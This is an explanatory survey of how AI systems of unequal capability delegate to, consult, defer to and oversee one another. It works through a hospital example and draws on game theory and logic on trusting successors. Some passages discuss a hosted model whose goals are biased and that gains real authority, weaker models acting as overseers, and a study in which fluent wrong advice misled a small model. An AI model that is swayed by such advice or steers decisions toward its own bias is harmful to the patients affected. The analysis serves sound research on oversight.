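# Delegation and deference between AI systems of unequal capability

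## What does it mean for one AI system to delegate or defer to another?

When one AI system delegates or defers to another, it lets the other settle a question that it might have settled itself. A system delegates when it gives another system a task and some authority to decide how to do it. A system defers when it adopts another's judgment, or obeys another's direction, instead of its own. Both are now ordinary engineering practice, often between systems of very unequal capability. For example, a small model on a laptop passes a hard question to a large one in a data centre, or a large model splits up a programming job and gives the pieces to cheaper models.

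The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with text. An *agent* is such a model with tools that let it search files, run code or place an order, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. An agent acts for a *principal*, the person or system whose instructions it gives weight to, and the principal can be another model. Two systems have a *capability gap* when one performs better than the other on a given kind of task. The weaker system is often a *local system*, which runs on equipment that its user or deployer controls. The stronger is often a *central system*, which a provider runs and others use over a network.

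### Handing over a task

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes delegation as agent A needing an action of agent B and including that action in its own plan. In weak delegation, A expects B to do the action anyway and plans around it, so B need not know that A is relying on it. In strict delegation, B knows that A relies on it and has accepted the task. Delegation also varies in how much A specifies. In closed delegation, A specifies the action and B executes it. In open delegation, A specifies a result and B has discretion over how to achieve it.

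A often leaves a task open because success depends on local, up-to-date knowledge that A lacks. Falcone and Castelfranchi go further, arguing that handing anything to an autonomous agent involves some openness, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. But the better an agent is at planning and choosing for itself, the more likely the result is to differ from what A had in mind.

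Later definitions differ on what the delegator hands over along with the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, includes only the authority to carry the task out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also includes responsibility and accountability. If the task goes wrong, a delegator who delegated badly is still answerable for the result under the narrower definition, whereas under the wider one some of the blame may have passed to whoever took on the work. The definition at the start of this section is the narrower kind, so accountability has to be argued for separately.

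### Giving way

The main distinction in deference is between belief and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something (a doctor's diagnosis is the standard case), from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. A model can likewise accept another system's answer or follow its directions, and it can easily do one without the other. It may carry out an instruction it considers probably mistaken, because its principal told it to follow the other system on such matters. It may also accept the other system's diagnosis but not order treatment, because that is a physician's job.

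Views of deference differ on how much of its own judgment the deferring party should give up. In *Deference to Experts*, the philosopher Worsnip contrasts giving an expert's word significant weight with a "strong view", on which laypeople set their own assessment aside entirely and believe what the expert tells them. The strong view borrows Joseph Raz's idea of a preemptive reason, which replaces a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Its defenders argue that laypeople who combine the expert's opinion with their own reading of the evidence mostly add mistakes, and that they tend to overrate that reading. Jennifer Lackey objects that experts sometimes assert things that are obviously absurd, and that people need to keep some judgment of their own to notice. Both points seem to apply to AI systems. A small model that keeps second-guessing a much better one about drug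 doses will mostly do harm, but it should still catch a misplaced decimal point that makes a dose ten times too large.

A weaker model consults a stronger one when it asks a question and weighs the reply against its own view. It defers only if it adopts the reply in place of that view. In *escalation*, it passes the decision itself to a stronger system or to a person.

### A hospital with two models

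A hospital might run a model on its own servers. This on-site model has access to the patient records and can order drugs and tests. It can also consult a stronger model hosted elsewhere by a provider, which receives only what the on-site model sends.

Part of this example already exists. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that University Hospital Bonn runs for more than 10,000 employees on a single server with eight graphics processors, behind firewalls that block outside connections. The model helps with text, such as translating and correcting radiology reports, and the hospital ruled out autonomous clinical decisions. The power to place orders and the connection to an outside provider are therefore assumptions of the example.

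*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) gives the usual reason for not sending everything to the stronger model: commercial models require patient data to leave the hospital, which raises problems under American and European privacy law. It treats models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) as the ones that suit a hospital's resources, although Bonn's local model has 671 billion. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, notes that a contract with the vendor can cover health data, so the legal barrier is not absolute.

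Even a single question to the hosted model can identify a patient. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted at a named hospital three months ago, takes aspirin daily and wants advice on exercise. The age, hospital, operation and medication together identify the patient without a name, but if all of them are removed, the hosted model has nothing to base its advice on.

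### Capability, authority and access

People often confuse capability, authority and access, and the hospital example helps to separate them. Capability is the ability to decide well, authority is the right to decide, and access is the technical means to act. The hosted model may be the best at choosing an antibiotic and have neither the authority to choose one nor the access to order it. The on-site model has access, but its authority depends on what the hospital has told it to do. If the ordering system would accept an opioid prescription from the on-site model, the model has access, but perhaps nobody ever authorised it to prescribe opioids.

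Engineers have a practical reason to use access as a proxy for authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that it is hard to constrain everything an agent might do and much easier to constrain the resources it can reach. The paper also lists conditions that a delegation can carry. For example, the on-site model might be allowed to order antibiotics only for patients on that ward, only until the night shift ends, or only when two of three named physicians approve. The hospital might also limit how many further steps the model can delegate this power. These conditions make the model's access match its authority more closely, but someone still has to decide what that authority is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines authority by a mandate, independently of how the agent behaves. It treats behaviour outside the mandate as an authority violation, distinct from losses that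 arise within the mandate and from lack of skill.

The right to decide may give a party little control if it cannot judge the advice it gets. Economists therefore distinguish formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

Capability has no single scale either. *EHR-R1* (2025) compared models on decision tasks drawn from electronic health records, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right answers without adding wrong ones. A 72-billion-parameter model specially trained on such records averaged 0.67. DeepSeek-R1, the general model that Bonn installed, is about nine times as large but averaged 0.30, below a medical model with 27 billion parameters. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found similarly that clinical models with 345 million parameters beat much larger general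 models that researchers had prompted but not retrained. Neither comparison includes the hosted models of late 2026, and newer general models can catch up with specially trained ones.

An advantage that comes from having information is harder to erase. Suppose a patient's kidney function fell overnight, and the patient needs an antibiotic that the kidneys clear. The hosted model may be far better at pharmacology, but the on-site model is the stronger party in choosing this morning's dose because it has the laboratory result. It remains the stronger party until it sends the result to the hosted model, and it will only send what it recognises as relevant.

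### Four arrangements

*The stronger directs the weaker.* A large model breaks a software project into parts, assigns each part to a smaller model, and combines the results. The large model is the *orchestrator* and the smaller ones are its *subagents*. In the hospital, the hosted model would plan a patient's whole course of tests and treatment, and the on-site model would keep its access and use it to fetch results and place orders as instructed. The stronger party may assume an ability that the weaker lacks, or the weaker may go along with a bad instruction that it should have challenged. Tomašev and colleagues describe these failures with a term from aviation, "authority gradient".

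*The weaker system does the work and consults the stronger one.* The AI company Anthropic sells a product that works this way. *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes how a smaller Claude model, the *executor*, runs a task from start to finish and calls on a larger one, the *advisor*, when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. The advisor sends back a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and never uses tools itself. This is meant to save money, since the expensive model writes only a short plan (typically 400 to 700 tokens, or word fragments) and the cheaper one does the rest. In the hospital, the on-site model manages the patient's admission and asks the hosted model about the antibiotic dose. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) describes a similar proposal, in which a local model does the screening and basic diagnosis and calls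 a cloud model only for complex cases. The hospital would need to change one detail of the commercial version, because Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation says the advisor reads the full conversation, which on a ward could contain most of a patient's record.

*The weaker checks the stronger.* A small model runs tests on code that a large model wrote and rejects whatever fails. This makes the small model an *overseer*, a system that judges another's work and can accept, reject or stop it. In the hospital, the hosted model would draft a medication plan, and the on-site model would compare it with the patient's allergies and refuse to order anything that conflicts. The arrangement is most likely to work where checking is much easier than doing, as with code or mathematical proofs that software can verify, and least likely to work in tasks like open-ended research. In any delegation, someone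 has to decide who, if anyone, checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options for a delegating agent: leave the check to the agent that does the work, give it to a third agent, do it itself, or go without.

*The two act for different parties.* A shopper's assistant on a phone negotiates a price with a retailer's larger model. The hospital's model and the provider's might negotiate what a consultation costs and how much patient data the provider may keep. The definitions above fit these cases less well. Falcone and Castelfranchi expressly set aside agents with goals of their own, and the conflicts they consider arise only when one agent tries to give more help than the other asked for. Worsnip's caution that recognised experts can have interests, and can lie, applies directly to a model that takes advice from a system acting for the other party.

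The same two models can go through all four relationships in one morning. The on-site model might consult the hosted model about a dose, then reject an unsafe plan, then carry out tasks for the hosted model, and finally dispute the bill with it.

### From contract nets to agent teams

Roles that shift in this way go back at least to *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which describes a way for computers in a network to share out work. A node with a task announces it and states who may apply. Idle nodes send bids that list their relevant abilities. The first node, now the manager, awards the contract, and the winner can split the task and become a manager in turn. In Smith's worked example, a network that maps vehicle traffic, each side had something the other lacked, since the managers had ample processing power but no sensors and the bidders had sensors but little processing power.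 Research on software agents took up the theory of delegation in the 1990s, and interest returned with language models as a question of cost. A *router* looks at a query and picks the model that will answer it. A *cascade* lets the small model answer first, scores the answer and escalates when the score is low. The models in both exchange little information with each other. Today's agent teams exchange more, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading AI companies now offer such teams for programming. In some teams one model delegates and integrates the results, while in others the members pick their own tasks. Smith's nodes filled fixed slots in a simple common code, but these agents write to one another in ordinary language that the recipient has to interpret, so nearly every delegation among them is open to some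 degree. Members of a team may differ in capability, although every team in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments consisted of copies of a single model.

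## When should a weaker system hand a decision to a stronger one?

If two systems have the same goal, the weaker one should hand over a decision when the stronger one's chance of being right, minus the cost of asking, is higher than its own. In the hospital, say the on-site model has a 0.70 chance of choosing the right antibiotic and the hosted model has a 0.90 chance. Asking takes time and money and gives away some patient data. The hospital puts this cost at 0.05, which means that asking twenty times is as bad as one wrong antibiotic. Handing over is then worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and keeping the decision is worth 0.70, so the on-site model should hand over. It should keep the decision only where its own chance is above 0.85. (The 0.05 depends on the stakes. If a wrong antibiotic did ten times as much harm, the same question would cost only 0.005.)

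*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves a version of this rule for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, that can hand cases to an expert. The classifier and expert together make the fewest errors if the classifier hands over every case where the expert is at least as likely to be right. The proof leaves out the penalty for asking, but Mozannar and Sontag note that it is easy to add. They trace the problem back to Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that may decline to answer. If declining carries a fixed penalty c, the program should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In the hospital, handing over a case carries a penalty of 0.15 (the hosted model's 0.10 chance of error plus 0.05 for asking), so Chow's rule gives the same threshold of 0.85.

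The two rules agree here because the hosted model has the same chance of being right in every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves more generally that a rule based on the program's own confidence is enough when the other decision-maker's expected loss is constant, though that loss usually varies.

### Uncertainty and expected gain

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a form of it that lacks pigment. A rule that defers whenever the model is uncertain would send all of those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting this form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

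The same thing can happen between two AI systems, since both may have learned from similar data and may fail on the same hard cases. Suppose that on a rare fungal infection the on-site model has a 0.40 chance of being right and the hosted model 0.42, while on adjusting a dose for weak kidneys the figures are 0.80 and 0.97. If the on-site model asks whenever its confidence is below 0.60, it gets both cases wrong. It pays 0.05 for a gain of 0.02 on the infection, and it gives up a net gain of 0.12 on the dose. (Neither model should really be deciding about the infection, and the on-site model should escalate it to a physician.)

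The hosted model's chance of being right also depends on what the on-site model sends it. If the on-site model removes so many identifying details that this chance drops from 0.90 to 0.72, asking is worth only 0.67 and the on-site model should decide for itself. Both of these papers allow for an expert who has information the classifier lacks. But in the hospital, the weaker model often has the extra information, so it has to estimate how well the stronger one will do without it.

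Engineers still use uncertainty as the trigger because a system can measure its own uncertainty more easily than another system's advantage. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) have a small model operate a computer and hand control to Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, when its internal state resembles those from its past failures. They describe the risk of failure as a proxy for the benefit of handing over. On a benchmark of computer tasks, this method beat handing over the same share of tasks at random by 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points, so the proxy is somewhat useful. But they also assume that what makes the small model uncertain tends to be difficult for the large one too. If so, the method may hand over some tasks where the stronger model helps least.

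The stronger system's strengths should also affect how the weaker one is trained. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier is too simple to handle both groups. A classifier trained without regard to the expert is likely to fit neither group, but one trained together with the rule for passing cases on can specialize in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. So a hospital with a reliable hosted model might do better to train its own model on the cases where the hosted one is weak.

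A weaker system that asks for advice but keeps the decision also has to allow for the harm that bad advice can do. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a model consults others when the expected gain from reliable advice is at least as large as the expected loss from unreliable advice. If the model is right 70% of the time alone, 90% with reliable advice and 50% with unreliable advice, it should consult when at least half the advice is reliable. If it were right 80% of the time alone, 90% with reliable advice and 60% with unreliable advice, at least two thirds of the advice would have to be reliable.

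### When the goals differ

So far the hosted model could be wrong about the right antibiotic, but its objective was to find it. Now suppose its objective is slightly different. The right length of an antibiotic course lies between 5 and 15 days, and every length in that range is equally likely. The hosted model can work out the right length for each patient, and the on-site model cannot. However, the hosted model's objective favours courses one day longer than the right length, perhaps because its provider worries about being blamed for relapses.

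This is an instance of the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a better-informed sender advises a receiver who then acts. In the standard version, the right decision lies between 0 and 1, the sender prefers a decision higher than the right one by a bias b, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it prefers. Here 0 stands for 5 days, 1 stands for 15 days, and b is 0.1. The decision can go above 1, so a 16-day course is possible.

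If the on-site model decides alone, its best guess is the midpoint, 10 days. Its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 on the scale, so its average squared error is a third of 0.5 squared, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

*Deciding on advice.* If the on-site model always prescribed the number of days the hosted model recommended, the hosted model would recommend one day too many. The on-site model could subtract a day, but the hosted model would then add another, and so on, so the on-site model cannot believe an exact figure. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the sender (here, the hosted model) in effect reports only a range that contains the right answer. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the messages have no direct effect on either side's payoff and do not bind anyone.

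With a bias of one day there are at most two ranges, 5 to 8 days and 8 to 15 days. The on-site model prescribes the midpoint of whichever range it receives, either 6.5 or 11.5 days. The boundary has to be at 8 days because the hosted model would choose 9 days for a patient who needs 8, and 9 is equally far from 6.5 and 11.5. A third range will not fit in the 10 days available, because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, and three such ranges would take up more than 12 days. If a range covers a fraction L of the 10 days, the right answer falls in it with probability L, and the expected loss within it is L²/12. The two ranges cover 0.3 and 0.7 of the span, so the total expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

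More conversation hardly helps. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) show in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that if the receiver can ignore what it hears, neither a longer exchange nor a neutral mediator can bring its loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here.

Under full handover, the hosted model prescribes one day too many for every patient, so the loss is b², or 0.010, a third of the loss from taking advice. The typical error (the square root of the loss) is 2.9 days for deciding alone, 1.8 days for taking advice and 1 day for full handover.

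With a bias of three days, the order changes. Full handover now loses 0.09, more than the 0.083 lost by ignoring the hosted model and giving every patient 10 days. A single round of advice no longer helps, because a second range would have to be 12 days longer than the first, so the loss stays at 0.083. Several rounds of talk can still convey a little, but by Goltsman and colleagues' formula they cannot bring the loss below 0.07.

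*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the antibiotic example, advice with two ranges loses b² + 1/48, while full handover loses only b². Full handover also beats deciding alone until the bias reaches about 2.9 days.

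The weaker system's uncertainty matters as much as the stronger system's bias. Suppose the on-site model can already narrow the right length down to a five-day range. Its loss from deciding alone falls to 0.021, so it should accept a bias of at most about 1.4 days. The better informed the weaker system is, the less bias it should accept. If the hosted model's estimates also have random errors, with an average square of v, the loss from full handover is b² + v. An unbiased model that typically misses by three days therefore causes as much loss as one that always adds three.

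### A limited mandate

The on-site model can do better than full handover by letting the hosted model choose any length up to a limit. Economists call this the delegation problem. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes a principal that commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets a better-informed but biased agent pick from it. The paper shows that the best set is a single unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are close enough. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977 and proving that such a range is best in the case used here.

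The best limit is 1 − b, or 14 days when the bias is one day. The hosted model then prescribes one day too many for patients who need up to 13 days, and 14 days for everyone else. Those other patients need between 13 and 15 days, with an average of 14, so the cap removes the bias for them as a group, though individual errors range from one day too many to one day too few. Their average squared error is b²/3 instead of b². They are a fifth of all patients, so the total loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087.

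A cap helps more when the bias is larger. With a bias of three days, the limit drops to 12 days and the loss is 0.054, so capped handover is the best of the four arrangements even though full handover is the worst.

| Arrangement | Loss when b = 0.1 | Loss when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Decide after one round of advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Hand over fully | 0.010 | 0.090 |
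| Hand over up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

In this example, a capped handover beats deciding alone for any bias below half the scale. Goltsman and colleagues also found that a more elaborate scheme, with some randomness in the decision, could not improve on the cap.

Both kinds of handover work only if the on-site model sticks to them. When the hosted model picks 9 days, the on-site model can infer that the right length is 8 and has an incentive to prescribe that instead. If it does so regularly, the hosted model has a reason to pick 10, and the two are back to cheap talk. A veto can cause similar trouble, because the hosted model may adjust its choices to avoid it. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Software may keep such commitments better than people do. For example, a hospital can set its ordering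 system to reject any course longer than 14 days and accept everything else without review.

The best mandate changes if the stronger system must work to find the answer. Ball and Gao study an agent that starts out uninformed and decides how hard to investigate. If the hosted model skips the analysis, its best guess is 11 days (the 10-day average plus its bias). The hospital can discourage this by forbidding courses of around 11 days. A hosted model that hasn't analyzed the patient's case would then have to pick a length it expects to be too short or too long, so it has more reason to do the analysis. Under some conditions, Ball and Gao find that a slightly biased agent is better for the principal than an unbiased one. A biased agent's uninformed guess differs from what the principal would choose without information, so the principal loses less by forbidding it.

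The weaker system may also have a reason to keep the decision. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with control over the decision learns only what it needs to pick its own favourite action, but one that has to persuade a decision-maker who discounts self-serving advice can have a reason to learn things that are equally useful to both.

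### Formal and real authority

When the on-site model receives "8 to 15 days", it can still pick the number itself. Often, though, the hosted model sends a complete treatment plan with a dozen drugs and tests, which the on-site model can only approve or refuse.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this situation in 1997. In their model, a principal faces several possible projects that it cannot tell apart, and at least one would be very harmful, so it would be reckless for the principal to choose one without more information. The agent may know more and propose a project. If their interests overlap enough that the proposal is better on average than doing nothing, the principal does best to approve it. The agent then has real authority over the decision, although the principal keeps formal authority.

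This can happen even if the on-site model is neither gullible nor obedient, because approving is the best it can do with the information it has. If it can properly evaluate one plan in five, it can overrule the hosted model on those plans, but the hosted model effectively decides the rest, even though the hospital's records would show the on-site model approving or refusing every plan. When decisions are only yes or no and the weaker system always approves its adviser's recommendations, the adviser has as much control as it would after a full handover.

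Real authority also shifts with circumstances. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common on a hospital ward. An on-site model that checks ten plans an hour during the day may have to check forty at night, with less computation for each. The hosted model then decides more in practice, even though the on-site model's formal powers haven't changed.

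Aghion and Tirole argue that an agent with more real authority has more reason to look for good projects, because the principal is less likely to overrule it. But the principal loses control over which good project it gets.

### Where AI systems break the assumptions

The antibiotic example gave the on-site model the size and direction of the hosted model's bias. A real hospital would probably know neither, and the provider could change both with an update. A cap still gives some protection. If the hospital sets it at 14 days because it believes the bias is one day, but the bias is really three, the loss is about 0.063, compared with 0.083 from deciding alone and 0.09 from full handover. But a cap only protects against courses that are too long. If the hosted model chooses courses that are three days too short, it never reaches the cap and the loss is 0.09 again. A hospital that does not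 know the direction of the bias needs a minimum course length as well as a maximum.

A single number may also describe the bias wrongly. A hosted model might favour long courses of one drug, short courses of another, and its provider's products wherever they come up. It is harder to say whether a weaker system can ever have good grounds to trust a stronger one whose choices it cannot predict, and these delegation models assume an answer.

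The handover rule has a similar problem, because somebody has to supply the 0.70 and the 0.90. Feng and colleagues' system starts with no information about any adviser's reliability and updates its estimates as feedback shows which answers were correct. This suits tasks where feedback comes quickly. On a hospital ward, it may take weeks to learn whether an antibiotic was the right one, and staff may never find out. How well current models estimate their own chances of being right also has to be tested by experiment.

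The models also describe a single decision, while a hospital makes thousands. Repetition lets the weaker side learn, and lets it withdraw a mandate that the stronger side abuses. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a long-lived principal that faces a new agent each period. They find that a mandate with a threshold tends to remain best when biases are small. Their setting resembles a local system that opens a new session with a hosted model for every question, except that the model's provider is also long-lived and may care about future business.

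The assumption that seems least safe to me to carry over is that the weaker party cannot be talked into a mistake.

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the receiver understands why the sender says what it says, so on average advice can never leave it worse off than ignoring the sender. Language models lack that protection. Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on a set of harder tasks, where it scored 66.5% alone and 69.8% after reading other models' answers. When they replaced a quarter of those answers with fluent, relevant and wrong ones, the score fell to 65.6%, slightly below working alone. When they replaced all of them, it fell to 50.6%. The same model still scored 68.6% in the worst case when it could decline to consult and gave more weight to advisers with a good record, largely because it asked on 21% of questions instead of 90%.

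## Can a weaker system have grounds to trust a stronger one it cannot predict?

So far the hospital's on-site model has had figures for how often the hosted model is right and how far its goals differ. The on-site model cannot get these figures by predicting the hosted model's choices, so its trust needs some other basis. If it could predict every choice, it would already have the answers and would have no reason to consult the hosted model.

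Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the problem using Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, since anyone able to do that could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it, and this let them predict something about the result. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact choices the reasoner cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than they are.

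Standard decision theory doesn't help much here because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Given Deep Blue's program and the position on the board, such an agent would know the next move. A real agent with the same information doesn't know the move if it hasn't done the computation, and standard theory does not represent that kind of ignorance.

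### Trust by proof

The earliest formal work on this problem, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), describes agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason for starting with such a strict standard. Engineers already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI about to build something smarter than itself might want similar confidence.

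Suppose agent A wants to switch on agent B, which reasons at least as strongly. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, but it may be able to prove that B acts only after proving its action safe. To conclude that all of B's actions will be safe, A also needs the premise that whatever B proves is true. A cannot prove this premise, even if B uses exactly the same axioms and rules as A, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

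By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable in this system", this is □(□P → P) → □P.

To see why, let P be the claim that a tenfold overdose is safe, and suppose the system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true". Now let S be the self-referential sentence "If I can prove S, then P is true."

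1. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it can prove S, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. S and "I can prove S" together imply P. So if the system can prove S, it can prove P.
3. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if I can prove S, then I can prove P".
4. It can also prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", by assumption. Combining the two, it can prove "if I can prove S, then P is true".
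5. That sentence is S. The system has therefore proved S, and by step 2 it can prove P.

The argument uses no facts about overdoses, so it works for any claim, including 0 = 1. A system that could vouch for all its own proofs in advance could therefore prove everything, true or false. If A is consistent, it cannot vouch for all its own proofs or all those of a successor with the same axioms. A successor with stronger axioms is no easier to trust, because it can prove everything A can, so vouching for it would include vouching for A. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

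A has the same trouble with an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not come from the capability gap. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes an agent that builds an assistant to look for proofs in the agent's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence that would permit the agent to act. The agent now knows that a proof exists, but it cannot conclude that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

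### What the ways around it cost

**Successors with weaker axioms.** A set of axioms cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but adding the axiom "whatever these axioms prove is true" creates a stronger set that can prove this about the original. So an agent can license a successor whose axioms are one step weaker than its own, and that successor can license another that is one step weaker still. An agent that starts with ten such extra axioms can begin a line of ten successors, the last of which cannot license another.

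The successor is weaker only in its axioms. It can still be a thousand times faster than its predecessor and much better at finding proofs, and the missing axioms would hardly matter for a question about drug doses. The larger problem is that a weak system may have no say in how the stronger one reasons, as when an on-site model consults an existing hosted model.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions in which the line of agents never ends and none falls below a set level of proving power. Weaver calls them clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". Such constructions also have to avoid the *procrastination paradox*. Imagine an agent that must press a button once, on any day. If it trusts tomorrow's agent to press it, it can wait. Tomorrow's agent can reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between two problems.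 They say that agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to procrastinate forever. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, describes constructions that avoid both problems, but it counts an agent's trust in its own reasoning among the remaining concerns. Demski and Garrabrant add that the results cover only limited agents, such as those that seek an outcome above some threshold rather than the best one.

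Weaver changes what counts as permission to act. The simplest change is for the agent to treat a proof by its assistant, a second agent that thinks but does not act, as equivalent to its own proof that a dose is safe. But this fails in some cases. For example, the agent may be able to prove that, for every number n, it has a proof that the dose is safe for patient n, and still be unable to conclude that the dose is safe for all patients.

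Weaver's full proposal uses *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. The agent can always infer "P is assertible" from "P", but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. Because of this restriction, the system can prove without contradiction that everything it proves is assertible. The agent then accepts "P is assertible" as permission to do whatever P would permit.

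This is enough for an agent that acts on reports from an assistant. Letting the assistant act is harder, because the agent would have to vouch in advance for every judgment the assistant might make. Weaver's solution is to forbid the assistant from acting. Anthropic's advisor arrangement divides the work the same way.

Under this ban, every action has to go through the first agent, which may be too slow or too unskilled to carry it out well. The ban may also limit the assistant less than it appears to, because if the first agent acts on every report, the assistant has real authority over the outcome. Weaver's agent also knows exactly which axioms its assistant uses, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a commercial language model.

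For cases where the second agent must act, Weaver offers a weaker guarantee. The first agent has to prove only that success is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on for some number of repetitions. Each successor has one fewer repetition to work with. Since the line of successors never ends, no ordinary whole number is large enough to start from, so Weaver has to introduce numbers that behave in a nonstandard way. He doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

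*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) drops an assumption made in many formal logics of knowledge and belief, that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. This assumption plays the same part as step 1 in the argument above, and without it Löb's theorem no longer follows. Ahrenbach's agents have consistent beliefs and true knowledge, but they do not always know whether they know something.

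That seems to describe people fairly, and probably language models too. But an agent that reasons by formal proof can't give up step 1, because a computer can always check whether something is a valid proof. Ahrenbach's logics also concern an agent's own beliefs and don't show when it may approve a successor.

### Trust by probability

Most real decisions rest on probabilities, and Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. Part of the reason is that step 2 combines two statements to reach a third. Someone who is 90% sure of each statement may be only 80% sure of the conclusion, so confidence can fall as the argument proceeds. Even so, many of the same obstacles reappear in early systems that assign probabilities to logical sentences, according to the *MIRI Technical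 Research Agenda*.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They prove that some agents that maximise expected utility trust themselves in this sense, provided that outcomes depend only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. In their first result, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation at once, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot foresee. Their second result lets the agent decide case by case, but also assumes that its separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. They describe their work as preliminary and far from giving significant practical advice.

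Philosophers have approached trust through the idea of an expert. In 1988 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that someone treats another party as an expert if, on learning that party's credence in a claim (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), they adopt it as their own. In symbols, P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x. If the on-site model treats the hosted model as an expert, has credence 0.6 that a drug is safe for a patient, and learns that the hosted model has 0.9, it should move to 0.9. It does not need to predict the hosted model's answer or follow its reasoning.

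The principle is too strict because it only works for experts who are certain of their own credences. Suppose the on-site model learns all of the hosted model's credences, so it is certain what they are. If it must agree with the hosted model about everything, the hosted model must be certain what they are too. But a real expert may be uncertain of its own credences. For example, the confidence a language model writes down can differ from the probability it computes internally for the same answer.

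Kevin Dorst and colleagues proposed a weaker principle in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Under this principle, someone who learns that the expert's credence in a claim is *at least* x should also have a credence of at least x. The same applies to estimates of other quantities, such as the number of days a patient needs an antibiotic. An expert can meet this condition even if it is somewhat unsure of its own opinions.

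Dorst and colleagues also prove that trusting an expert in this way is equivalent to preferring, for any decision, to let the expert's opinions settle it, which links deference about beliefs to the delegation of decisions. Suppose the hospital wants a drug given only if it is at least 95% likely to be safe. An on-site model that trusts the hosted model in this sense can let the hosted model's credence determine whether to give the drug, and it would do the same if the threshold were 80% or 99%. However, the result assumes that whoever applies the expert's opinions does so in pursuit of the hospital's goals, which a biased hosted model would not do even if its credences were good.

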